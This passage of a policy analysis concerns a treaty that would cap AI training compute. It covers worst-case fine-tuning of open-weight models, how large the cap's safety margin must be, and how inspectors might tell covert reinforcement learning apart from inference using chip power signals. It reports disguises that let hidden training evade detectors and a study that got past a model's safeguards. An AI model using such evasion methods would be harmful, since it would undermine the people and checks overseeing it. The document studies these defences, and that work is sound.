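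UK AISI has studied fine-tuning in small open models that work with protein data. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering the pretraining data was an effective safeguard but might not withstand fine-tuning.

### The evaluator and the state

A worst-case test is most informative when the model becomes dangerous. If a company can train a model past the threshold for a few million dollars, a government presumably can too. If the model stays below the threshold, the test shows only that one team failed with the money, data and methods it had.

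Compute may be the smallest of these limits. By the earlier estimate, 10^23 FLOP of RL takes 140,000 to 560,000 hours on an H100, which would cost $420,000 to $1.7 million at $3 an hour, roughly the price in PostTrainBench. The adversary in the gpt-oss study could therefore afford about one run at MIRI's post-training cap, or at least six with a budget close to $10 million. That budget is reasonable for a state that wants to stay small enough to hide, although OpenAI's actual run may have used less compute than it would buy. A state prepared to train on the scale of Composer 2 would need much more, roughly $38 million to $150 million at the same rates.

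A state could have a larger advantage in data. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete, and note that their cyber data contained no real attacks on previously unknown flaws. An intelligence agency may have a collection of such attacks. A weapons laboratory could also provide experts to score a model's answers, which would make RL possible in fields where a program can't score them.

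The study also barely explored continued pretraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that putting it back might improve the model further. They also found that their model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model that was trained on twice as much biological data, which is some evidence against an easy gain. But that comparison concerns the quantity of biological text in general, and a state would presumably choose its documents more carefully.

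In other respects the study may have overestimated the danger. Few organizations had RL methods as good as OpenAI's in August 2025, and the company knew its own model better than any outsider. A government without experienced AI researchers might have achieved less with the same budget. This reassurance is temporary at best, because methods spread and AI agents are getting better at post-training.

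Because OpenAI used o3 as the yardstick, any error in its judgment of o3 would carry over to gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model may also have been only slightly below the High threshold, since it matched o3 on SecureBio's tests and OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

Comparisons with other models make sense for a company deciding whether to publish weights, because withholding its own prevents little harm if equally capable weights are already public. Treaty inspectors, however, need to know whether a state could make a permitted model dangerous at all, which requires a fixed threshold.

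### How a verdict expires

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases can produce a dangerous open model even if each one adds little risk. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 70 on some test, and the best open model can reach 50 after fine-tuning. A developer finds that fine-tuning takes its new model to 54, and releases it because it considers the increase insignificant. Four more developers follow, each adding another four points, and the last model reaches 70 although each release changed little. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as the difference from existing models.

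A treaty that stopped new releases would end that process, but people could still find better ways to train the weights they already have, unless the treaty also restricted research, as MIRI's draft does. GLM-5.3 shows how much difference further training can make. Z.ai announced it in August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the two models share a base model and that every gain came from post-training. The card also reports that scores on tests of building attacks more than doubled, and that this ability developed faster than the company had expected.

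Z.ai reported that its model GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, according to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen. CAISI had measured 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 in its July assessment, and 57.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, so the comparison is rough. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

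CAISI's July assessment accurately described GLM-5.2, but within weeks it was a poor indication of what someone could make from the same base model. UK AISI had cautioned that its own results did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

GLM-5.3 does not show that a state could achieve as much on hidden chips. Z.ai is among the most experienced developers of open models. In the model card, it attributes the new ability to scaling up post-training but does not give the compute in FLOP. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that the company trained the model specifically for cyber tasks. As with Composer 2, the large gains came from training that may have far exceeded MIRI's cap.

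In any case, a state no longer needs to repeat the work. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to strengthen their safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then used simple techniques to get past those safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models.

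The gpt-oss verdict on cyberattacks is now an especially poor guide to open models in general. In August 2025, no model OpenAI tested could get through the company's simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3, with no extra training by the testers, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October, the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). These simulations differ from OpenAI's, and the corporate network had no active defenders. Still, the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss are evidently much less severe in newer open models, so training them for cyberattacks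 would probably achieve more.

The closed models used for comparison have also become more capable. In 2025, it was reassuring to find that an open model was weaker than the best closed model, because OpenAI judged even the best closed models to be well below its High threshold for cybersecurity. The same finding is much less reassuring in late 2026, when an open model can trail the frontier by half a year and still build working attacks on its own.

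In biology, the leading models have recently improved more slowly on some of the same tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61 percent on a test of practical virology, excluding questions it refused to answer, compared with 21.6 percent for human experts. The model scored only about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test and did worse than it on two others. If closed models level off, open models could catch up without any sudden advance, and a verdict that relied on their being behind would no longer hold.

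SecureBio now also tests whether models can carry out long technical projects, such as reproducing published biological AI tools. Someone who repeated the 2025 evaluation today would want to include such tasks and could reach a different conclusion about the same weights.

A treaty body could handle some of this by attaching a date, a compute budget and a list of methods to each test result, and by repeating the tests as methods improve. This would be cheap by the standards of arms control. Training each of the ten strongest permitted models in two fields, with 10^23 FLOP of RL per run, would cost about $8 million to $34 million in chip time, plus the cost of experiments and staff. But nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If a retest showed that a permitted model could now be trained to have a dangerous ability, the treaty body could only lower the cap on further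 training or search harder for hidden chips.

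## Setting compute caps with a safety margin

Compute caps could be set low enough that new models would not become dangerous even after covert post-training. The safety margin is the factor by which a cap lies below the compute thought to be dangerous. It has to cover the gain from post-training and any improvement in training methods while the cap is in force.

### A formula for the margin

Suppose that training a model from scratch becomes dangerous at *D* FLOP with today's methods. Post-training multiplies the model's effective compute by *g*, the compute-equivalent gain. Methods improve by a factor of *a* each year, so after *t* years a developer needs only 1/*a*^*t* as much compute for the same ability. To stay safe for *t* years, the cap must satisfy:

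cap < *D* / (*g* × *a*^*t*)

For illustration, let *D* = 10^26, *a* = 3 and *t* = 2. If *g* is 5, the margin is 5 × 3^2 = 45, and the cap must stay below about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If *g* is 20, the margin is 180 and the cap must stay below about 6 × 10^23. MIRI's general cap of 10^24 FLOP would be low enough in the first case but not in the second. None of these inputs is an established value.

A cheating state would ignore the post-training cap, so *g* has to be the gain from the most compute it could hide, which may be well above 10^23 FLOP. Better detection would reduce that amount and so allow a higher cap on new models.

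*D* also depends on which danger the treaty is meant to prevent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly took nearly 10^27 FLOP and is not a superintelligence, so *D* for superintelligence is probably above 10^26. *D* for cyberattacks may be much lower, since open-weight models can already build working attacks on a browser. A treaty meant to prevent several dangers has to use the lowest *D* among them.

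MIRI's halt might last for decades, and over long periods the improvement in methods outweighs everything else in the formula. With *g* = 5 and *a* = 3, a cap meant to last even ten years would have to be below 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about six hours at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization.

The treaty could instead start with a higher cap and keep lowering it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly, because better methods would soon make any fixed one obsolete. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it. Lowering the cap also does not affect models that developers have already trained under the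 old one.

### How fast methods improve

Estimates of *a* vary widely. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* uses a factor of about 3 a year, from a 2024 study, but adds that recent progress appears much faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 when post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

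The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several ability levels, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implies a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average implies 60. The forecast for the following year was a factor of about 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

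With *D* = 10^26 and *t* = 2, these estimates give very different caps. The last column shows how long a cap of 10^24 FLOP would remain low enough.

| Annual improvement (*a*) | Cap if *g* = 5 | Cap if *g* = 20 | Life of a 10^24 cap if *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.3 years |
| 3 (MIRI's allowance) | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 years |
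| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 | 1.3 years |
| 20 (MIRI's 2025 forecast) | 5 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 year |
| 60 (MIRI's highest estimate) | 5.6 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 9 months |

At a factor of 60, the cap would be below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft starts to require a report.

The highest figures probably overstate the margin a treaty needs. They rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making a model equally better at real work. They also include improvements in post-training, so combining them with a large *g* may count some progress twice. Finally, they measure how little compute developers need to match an ability that some model already has, often with the help of that model's outputs. A state trying to reach an ability that no model has would not have that help.

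Capping compute might itself reduce *a*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress, because some innovations save more compute at larger scales. According to Epoch AI, switching from the LSTM, an older design, to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds generally, developers restricted to small runs would benefit less from new methods. But the paper's experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, far below any proposed cap, and left out gains from better data. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the progress, and a compute cap does much less to stop improvements in data.

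### Models that already exceed the cap

The formula fails for the models that a state would be most likely to choose, because it only limits how strong new models can be, and dozens of permitted models already exceed MIRI's general cap. Scher and colleagues cite arms treaties that set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships, but a government can't scrap model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

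For these models, the limit has to apply to further training. A base model trained with *B* FLOP using today's methods stays below the danger level, *D*, only while *B* × *g* is less than *D*, where *g* is the gain from post-training. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so if *D* is 10^26, the gain must stay below 20. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it must stay below 2, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP reaches the danger level without any post-training.

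To set a cap, negotiators would need to know how much post-training compute produces a given gain in ability, but no agreed scaling rule exists. Researchers have studied how ability grows with compute in pretraining, but MIRI lists the effect of compute in post-training and inference among the main uncertainties in its approach. Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend. Even with better data, a single rule might not be possible because gains vary so much from task to task.

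MIRI's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its general cap, is a judgment. MIRI offers no calculation to show that the strongest permitted models would remain safe if post-trained with less compute than that. The case for a separate post-training limit, which DeepSeek-R1-Zero illustrates, is more persuasive than the case for this particular number.

### Why MIRI chose its limits

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows *D* in the formula, the amount of compute needed to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or an AI with any other notable dangerous ability.

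Scaling laws aren't enough to set the caps, because they predict a model's error at predicting text, and negotiators would still have to work out what that error means for real-world abilities. The laws also hold only if algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible once a halt has effectively stopped progress in both, but a treaty needs its first caps before then.

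MIRI calls its general cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available before the agreement. It also gambles that runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would monitor, would be insufficient even with methods developed in secret.

MIRI defends a low cap by comparing AI development to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. It also cites signs that existing models are close to some dangerous abilities, including AI companies' admissions that they can't rule out giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI's cap allows for the time needed to conclude a treaty, which it imagined taking effect a year or two after its proposal. By then, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable. If training becomes 3 times as efficient each year, that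 delay alone uses up a safety margin of 3 to 9 times.

MIRI wants to stop superintelligence, and it would accept models somewhat better than today's if it knew they were safe. It doesn't know how much better they could safely be, so it recommends staying below the current frontier. Someone worried mainly about job losses might want the same cap because even small improvements could affect employment.

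### Approved techniques and restricted research

No cap can last for decades if methods keep improving at near the current rate, so Scher and colleagues propose slowing that improvement directly. One way is to limit declared runs to a list of approved techniques, which MIRI expects would include only methods that predate the agreement. If inspectors found a newer method in a developer's code, they would also have evidence of illegal research. The treaty's technical body would also test the models from these runs to see whether the same amount of compute was producing more ability than before, and could adjust the caps accordingly.

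Inspectors can't compare the code of a hidden run with the list, so the list helps against covert post-training only by making new methods less useful to legitimate developers, who then have less reason to invent them.

The draft would also restrict research into new methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify each kind of research as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research, and nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities.

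The United States and China would verify the bans by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development.

Without such restrictions, they argue, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, then in two and a half years one H100 will be able to do what takes 16 today. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

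A perfect ban would slow the growth of the threat from covert post-training, but a state could still use any technique published before the treaty.

### How much caps alone would slow innovation

Research takes compute too, so caps might slow the improvement of methods even without a ban on research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft, estimated the compute used in each innovation's original experiments and the speed of the hardware, then checked which innovations would have been possible under various caps.

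A cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, from 2019, would still have allowed researchers to develop about half of the 36 techniques, and so would a limit of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could test them without a large training run. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's draft requires a report.

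Among the innovations that took substantial compute, the compute they used grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that growth continued until 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow innovation more.

The study counts only published experiments, so it omits many failures and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps at large scale. It therefore underestimates how much compute innovation took. But researchers with little compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

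Barnett also leaves out innovations in post-training, which matter most for covert post-training. He suggests that they may take less compute to develop than innovations in pretraining, although this could change as developers spend more on RL. If he is right, caps would slow them even less. He concludes that governments would probably have to combine caps with legal restrictions.

### Objections to restricting research

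Critics can fairly say that this makes the treaty far more intrusive than a limit on data centers. Governments would decide what scientists may publish and teach, and would track people because of what they know. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against its opponents. The restrictions might not work, because Barnett's results suggest that a small group with a few chips can make important discoveries. A state could also keep the researchers in its secret program away from foreign interviewers.

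Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and concede that a project on alternative kinds of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. But they argue that the restrictions would be narrow and have precedents, such as a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. They also expect an uncontrolled race to superintelligence to concentrate power far more than the treaty would.

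Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He adds that few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret program without anyone noticing. But if AI systems learn to do the research, tracking human researchers will achieve much less. Barnett makes a stronger case that a long halt needs research restrictions than that states could enforce them.

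Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. Companies would open their research to one another and to the public, and governments would then decide which practices to ban. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 essay by a member of the nonprofit evaluator METR, argues that outsiders could then see directly whether a company was following the rules. It acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead. Transparency would also help covert post-training, since a secret project could read about every improvement in methods. It makes violations by known developers easier to see but leaves *a* in the formula high for everyone.

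### The cost to useful AI

MIRI estimates that a training run at its general cap would cost about a million dollars. A treaty with that cap would forbid training runs that a small company could afford, including runs that would produce models weaker than many already in public use. The post-training cap would have ruled out commercial products such as Cursor's Composer 2. If *D* is 10^29, the world would give up years of better medicine, science and software for very little extra safety.

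MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would waste a huge amount of value, and its draft lists lost benefits, as well as costs to industry and financial markets, among its drawbacks. But existing models would stay in use, and the technical body could grant exemptions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about *D*. Someone who thinks there is even a modest chance that superintelligence needs little more compute than today's models will consider the losses from a low cap small compared with the risk it reduces, especially since nobody could undo the mistake of setting the cap too high.

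A safety margin in the compute cap is a weaker defense against covert post-training than against superintelligence trained from scratch. Lowering the cap on new models from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP has large downsides, and a state could still start post-training from older models.

### Caps too low to monitor

A wide margin also makes the treaty harder to enforce, because it lowers the cap and smaller training runs are easier to hide. If inspectors can't verify the cap, it might restrain only honest states, while governments suspect each other of cheating.

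In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine which parts of enforcement would fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. They expect the search for existing hidden chips to fail first. They expect states to remain able to control chips in monitored facilities, if necessary by switching them off, and to track new chips from the few factories that make them. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of the other 4.5 million have no known owner.

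MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s, and says it gave ease of monitoring little weight. One defense of this choice is that a low cap doesn't make large violations harder to detect. A run of 10^26 FLOP is as easy to detect under a cap of 10^24 as under a cap of 10^25, and a state that exceeds a low cap only slightly should gain little. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if production tracking works, inspectors need to find hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins, because nobody can hide new ones later.

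The first of these replies depends on the cap still having some margin. A cap set exactly at the formula's limit has no margin left after *t* years, so even a small violation could then be dangerous. If a permitted model is already close to a dangerous ability, there may be no margin from the start. Without a margin, the treaty depends on finding clusters of a few hundred chips, and detection is weakest for clusters that small.

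### Capping abilities instead of compute

Since compute is only a proxy for what models can do, a treaty could limit their abilities directly, regardless of how developers trained them. This would avoid much of the burden on harmless AI. It would also cover a training run that gave a model a forbidden ability while staying under every compute cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarizes Sara Hooker's criticism that fixed compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes quickly.

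MIRI would prefer to limit abilities too, but a model can be tested only after it exists, which may be too late. As Barnett explains in *The Closing Window*, developers routinely make many copies of a model during training, and the weights of the largest open models are only about a terabyte. Nobody has found a way to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Tests of ability are also imprecise, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends giving limits based on them their own substantial safety margin.

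Heim and Koessler propose using compute as an initial filter to decide which models need closer scrutiny. That works for a company that declares its model, but a state that trains one in secret won't submit it for testing. A treaty body can instead test the permitted base model before anyone cheats. If worst-case fine-tuning with 10^23 FLOP gave the base model a forbidden ability, the body would know that the post-training cap was too high for that model, without having to know *D*, *g* or *a*.

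## Telling reinforcement learning from inference by signals from the chips

Inspectors would have to enforce any treaty cap on post-training in data centers that also run permitted models for the public. They could ask to see the code, but operators would object to revealing trade secrets. Inspectors could instead infer what a chip is doing from physical signals such as its power draw. Three studies tested this in 2026, and their detectors recognize most ordinary training. But none of the studies included RL, the kind of post-training that looks most like inference.

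### Signals that training leaves

A step of ordinary training has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip computes predictions, as it does in inference. In the backward pass, it computes how to change the weights, and in the optimizer update, it applies the changes. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that it also takes about three times as much energy. An operator can spread this energy use over time but can't avoid it.

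The optimizer update does little arithmetic and mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that this dip distinguishes training from inference better than anything else in their recordings.

Memory use is a weaker clue. Full training needs about eight times as much memory per parameter as inference with 16-bit weights, but low-rank adaptation narrows the gap, and inference also fills memory with a cache of the text it has processed.

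Chips that train a model together exchange results at every training step. They draw high power while calculating, then less while they wait for the exchange to finish. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with power falling by about 30 percent during the exchange.

Inference also produces repeating patterns in chips' power use. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded chips' power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs. A chip drew high power for a short time while it processed a prompt, then less power for longer while it generated the answer token by token. When many requests started together, they tended to finish together, so the pattern repeated.

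No single measurement separates reinforcement learning (RL) from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations that involved no training, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range for training. Power levels also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with hiding training. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, reports that running the chips at lower clock speeds reduced the energy RL used per token by up to 28 percent. Detectors therefore look mainly for patterns over time.

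### Why RL is harder to recognize

RL includes a backward pass and an optimizer update, but generating rollouts takes most of its time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that training took 21 to 23 percent of each step in tests on 32 chips. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generation took over 90 percent of the time when the outputs were long.

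Generation accounts for a smaller share of the FLOP, 57 percent in the earlier example of an RL run that generates 800 billion tokens and trains on 200 billion.

The signals a detector could pick up depend on how the operator arranges the work. In the simplest layout, the same chips take turns generating and training. If training takes 22 percent of each step, a five-second recording made at a random moment will probably capture only generation. But ten such recordings have about a 92 percent chance of including some training, so repeated measurement could work well with this layout.

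Larger projects often use separate pools of chips for generation and training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster in which the training pool is the smaller of the two. The generating chips never perform a backward pass, so recording them would not capture one, however many recordings were made.

The updating chips do perform backward passes, but their average power can be low. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models. During RL on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the generating chips drew about 600 watts each. The updating chips drew only 130 to 220 watts each, because they spent about 75 percent of the time waiting for rollouts. Generation used 87 percent of the energy in this model's post-training. A detector that treated high power as a sign of training would have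 flagged the generating chips and missed the updating chips.

There may also be very few updating chips to find. In the example above, the updates take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. At the 15 to 35 percent utilization that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, 18 to 41 H100s could perform them in three months if they rarely had to wait. They could fit in one or two racks, in a data center that might have thousands.

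### Three detection studies

Rahman and Tajdari published their study in June, Gargiulo and Kulp theirs in September, and Kimpson and colleagues theirs in October. Each study uses signals from farther away from the chip than the one before, starting with the chip's own sensors and ending with the power supply of a whole data center.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
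|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine sensor readings from inside the chip | Current in one chip's power cables | Power used by a whole data center |
| Source of data | Nine models of Nvidia chip | One Nvidia H200 | Simulation |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20 (2 are enough) |
| Length of observation | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Result without disguise | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of training detected |
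| Detection of the best-disguised training | 43% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of day-long runs |
| RL tested | No | No | No |

Rahman and Tajdari collected readings such as power, temperature and memory use from 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. For comparison, they also ran 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads unrelated to AI, such as cryptocurrency mining. They used the data to build a random forest, which classifies each case by combining the results of many decision trees. It detected 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else as training.

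They then ran five rounds, inventing new disguises as the evader and retraining the detector on them. The detector recognized every disguise it had been trained on. Against unfamiliar ones, it caught 59 to 100 percent in the first round and 43 to 87 percent in the last, when the evader could study the detector's inner workings. Training spread across several chips was the easiest to catch, at 99.6 percent or better, and disguised low-rank adaptation on a single chip was the hardest. Covert post-training is more likely than frontier pretraining to use low-rank adaptation and few chips, so it is more likely to take the form that the detector catches least often.

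Rahman and Tajdari's workloads included fine-tuning of language models but no RL. They say they also did not test serving many users at once. Most monitored chips would be doing that under a treaty.

Their results also depend on sensor readings that haven't been falsified. The operator's own software reads the sensors and could report false values unless the hardware prevents it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks for signals that would remain informative even if inspectors could trust neither the chip nor the computer it sits in.

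Gargiulo and Kulp avoid the problem by using a probe that the inspectors would own. Their 930 recordings cover 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. They recorded the models during inference, full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation, and a form of training that updates the weights less often. The 97 percent accuracy is for models that were new to the detector.

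Another 680 recordings covered four kinds of disguise. When a detector was trained on three of them and tested on the fourth, it caught the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, with one exception. The exception was again disguised low-rank adaptation, but Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection there to at least 98 percent by adding a rule that checks for the dip in power at the optimizer update. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, though a state that was not in a hurry might accept the delay.

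The study's main weakness is that the models in its inference runs only processed input text and never generated any. Generating text takes up most of the time in RL rollouts. Like the optimizer update, it is limited by memory and draws less power than processing input does. The added rule might therefore produce false alarms on chips that are only answering questions.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a November follow-up test on a replica of the detector that had learned the disguises. On new recordings, the replica caught all three hidden training runs but also flagged every sample of permitted prompt reading as training. The new recordings differed from the original ones, so the result is not a fair measure of the detector's general accuracy, but it does show that a detector with excellent scores can fail on permitted work it has not learned.

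Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector on simulated power data, because operators keep measurements from real data centers confidential. The detector searches for the roughly once-a-second cycle of training and follows it as it speeds up or slows down, using a method borrowed from sonar. They set it to raise a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute windows. Only one of the eight kinds of disguise they tried was highly effective. Its strongest form hid training in 73 percent of windows but in only 13 percent of runs watched for a whole day. In small-scale tests, it nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model.

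These results are weak evidence about covert post-training, because the simulated violation is very large. The hidden run uses 90 percent of the power that goes to AI work, and even the compliant version of the data center contains four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs. The detector is set not to flag activity of that size. It could still detect a run that used 20 percent of the power, but by the earlier estimate an RL run at MIRI's post-training cap could use a thousandth of a very large site's capacity. Meters on individual racks would make a small run easier to detect.

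The detector also looks for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, while a full step of RL can take minutes. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured average rollout times of 7 to 10 minutes per step for an 8-billion-parameter model. If the chips take turns generating and training, a five-minute window could contain no training. The shorter cycles might still appear while the chips are training, but Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this.

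In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested such detectors against deliberate evasion. Researchers have since done so for ordinary training. For RL, they have added little to the suggestion in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that data from the chips might reveal it. Much of the missing work looks inexpensive. A team with a current probe and a few chips could measure the current drawn during RL on small open-weight models, in each of the common layouts, and compare it with the current drawn during real serving.

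### False alarms across 10,000 racks

Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 racks, and a detector checks each one every five minutes with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If no rack is training a model, each round of checks produces about 100 alarms, and a day produces 28,800. If two racks are training covertly and the detector flags training racks 96 percent of the time, a typical round has 102 alarms, of which 2 are real. Inspectors who investigated a random alarm would have about a 2 percent chance of finding a violation.

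Even a mediocre detector can be very useful if inspectors count its alarms over a whole day. A rack that does no training would trigger about 3 alarms in 288 checks. If the errors are independent and inspectors visit only racks with at least 12 alarms, they will visit less than one such rack a day on average. A rack whose training went undetected in 73 percent of the checks would still trigger about 78 alarms.

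But the errors may not be independent. Kimpson and colleagues point out that permitted work, such as testing models in bulk, can have a cycle like training's. If 1 percent of the racks did such work all day, inspectors would face the same 100 false alarms every day, and more measurement would only make the detector's results look more certain. Inspectors could keep a list of known innocent patterns for each site, but an operator who knew the list might exploit it.

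An operator may also have to reveal confidential work to clear a false alarm. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the operator could instead reproduce the alarm with a different, harmless workload.

Repeating the test can't help if rollouts and ordinary serving produce the same signals. A chip generating rollouts would then trigger about 3 alarms a day, the same as a chip doing ordinary serving. Similarly, in the data center study, about one in eight runs using the best disguise looked so much like permitted work that the test would probably never have flagged them, however long they continued.

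### Whether training and inference are converging

Some researchers think the line between training and inference is becoming less useful for governance, partly for physical reasons. Morrison and colleagues describe the part of RL that generates rollouts as functionally identical to large-scale inference. Gao and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, ran rollouts on chips that were also serving another model to users. They did this to save money, because serving chips used an average of only 19 percent of their computing capacity in one test. RL ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on a fixed set of chips, and the service still met its speed targets. *CTRL* (2026) describes a system that generates rollouts and trains on the same chips at the same time.

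If companies adopt such systems, mixed signals will become normal in data centers that obey the treaty, so inspectors will no longer be able to treat these signals as suspicious.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), compute governance focused on training because that used to be where developers created capability. Users can now get much more from a model by giving it more inference compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that rules tied only to training compute will eventually need support from checks on models' abilities or outputs. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring inference would be difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model in use.

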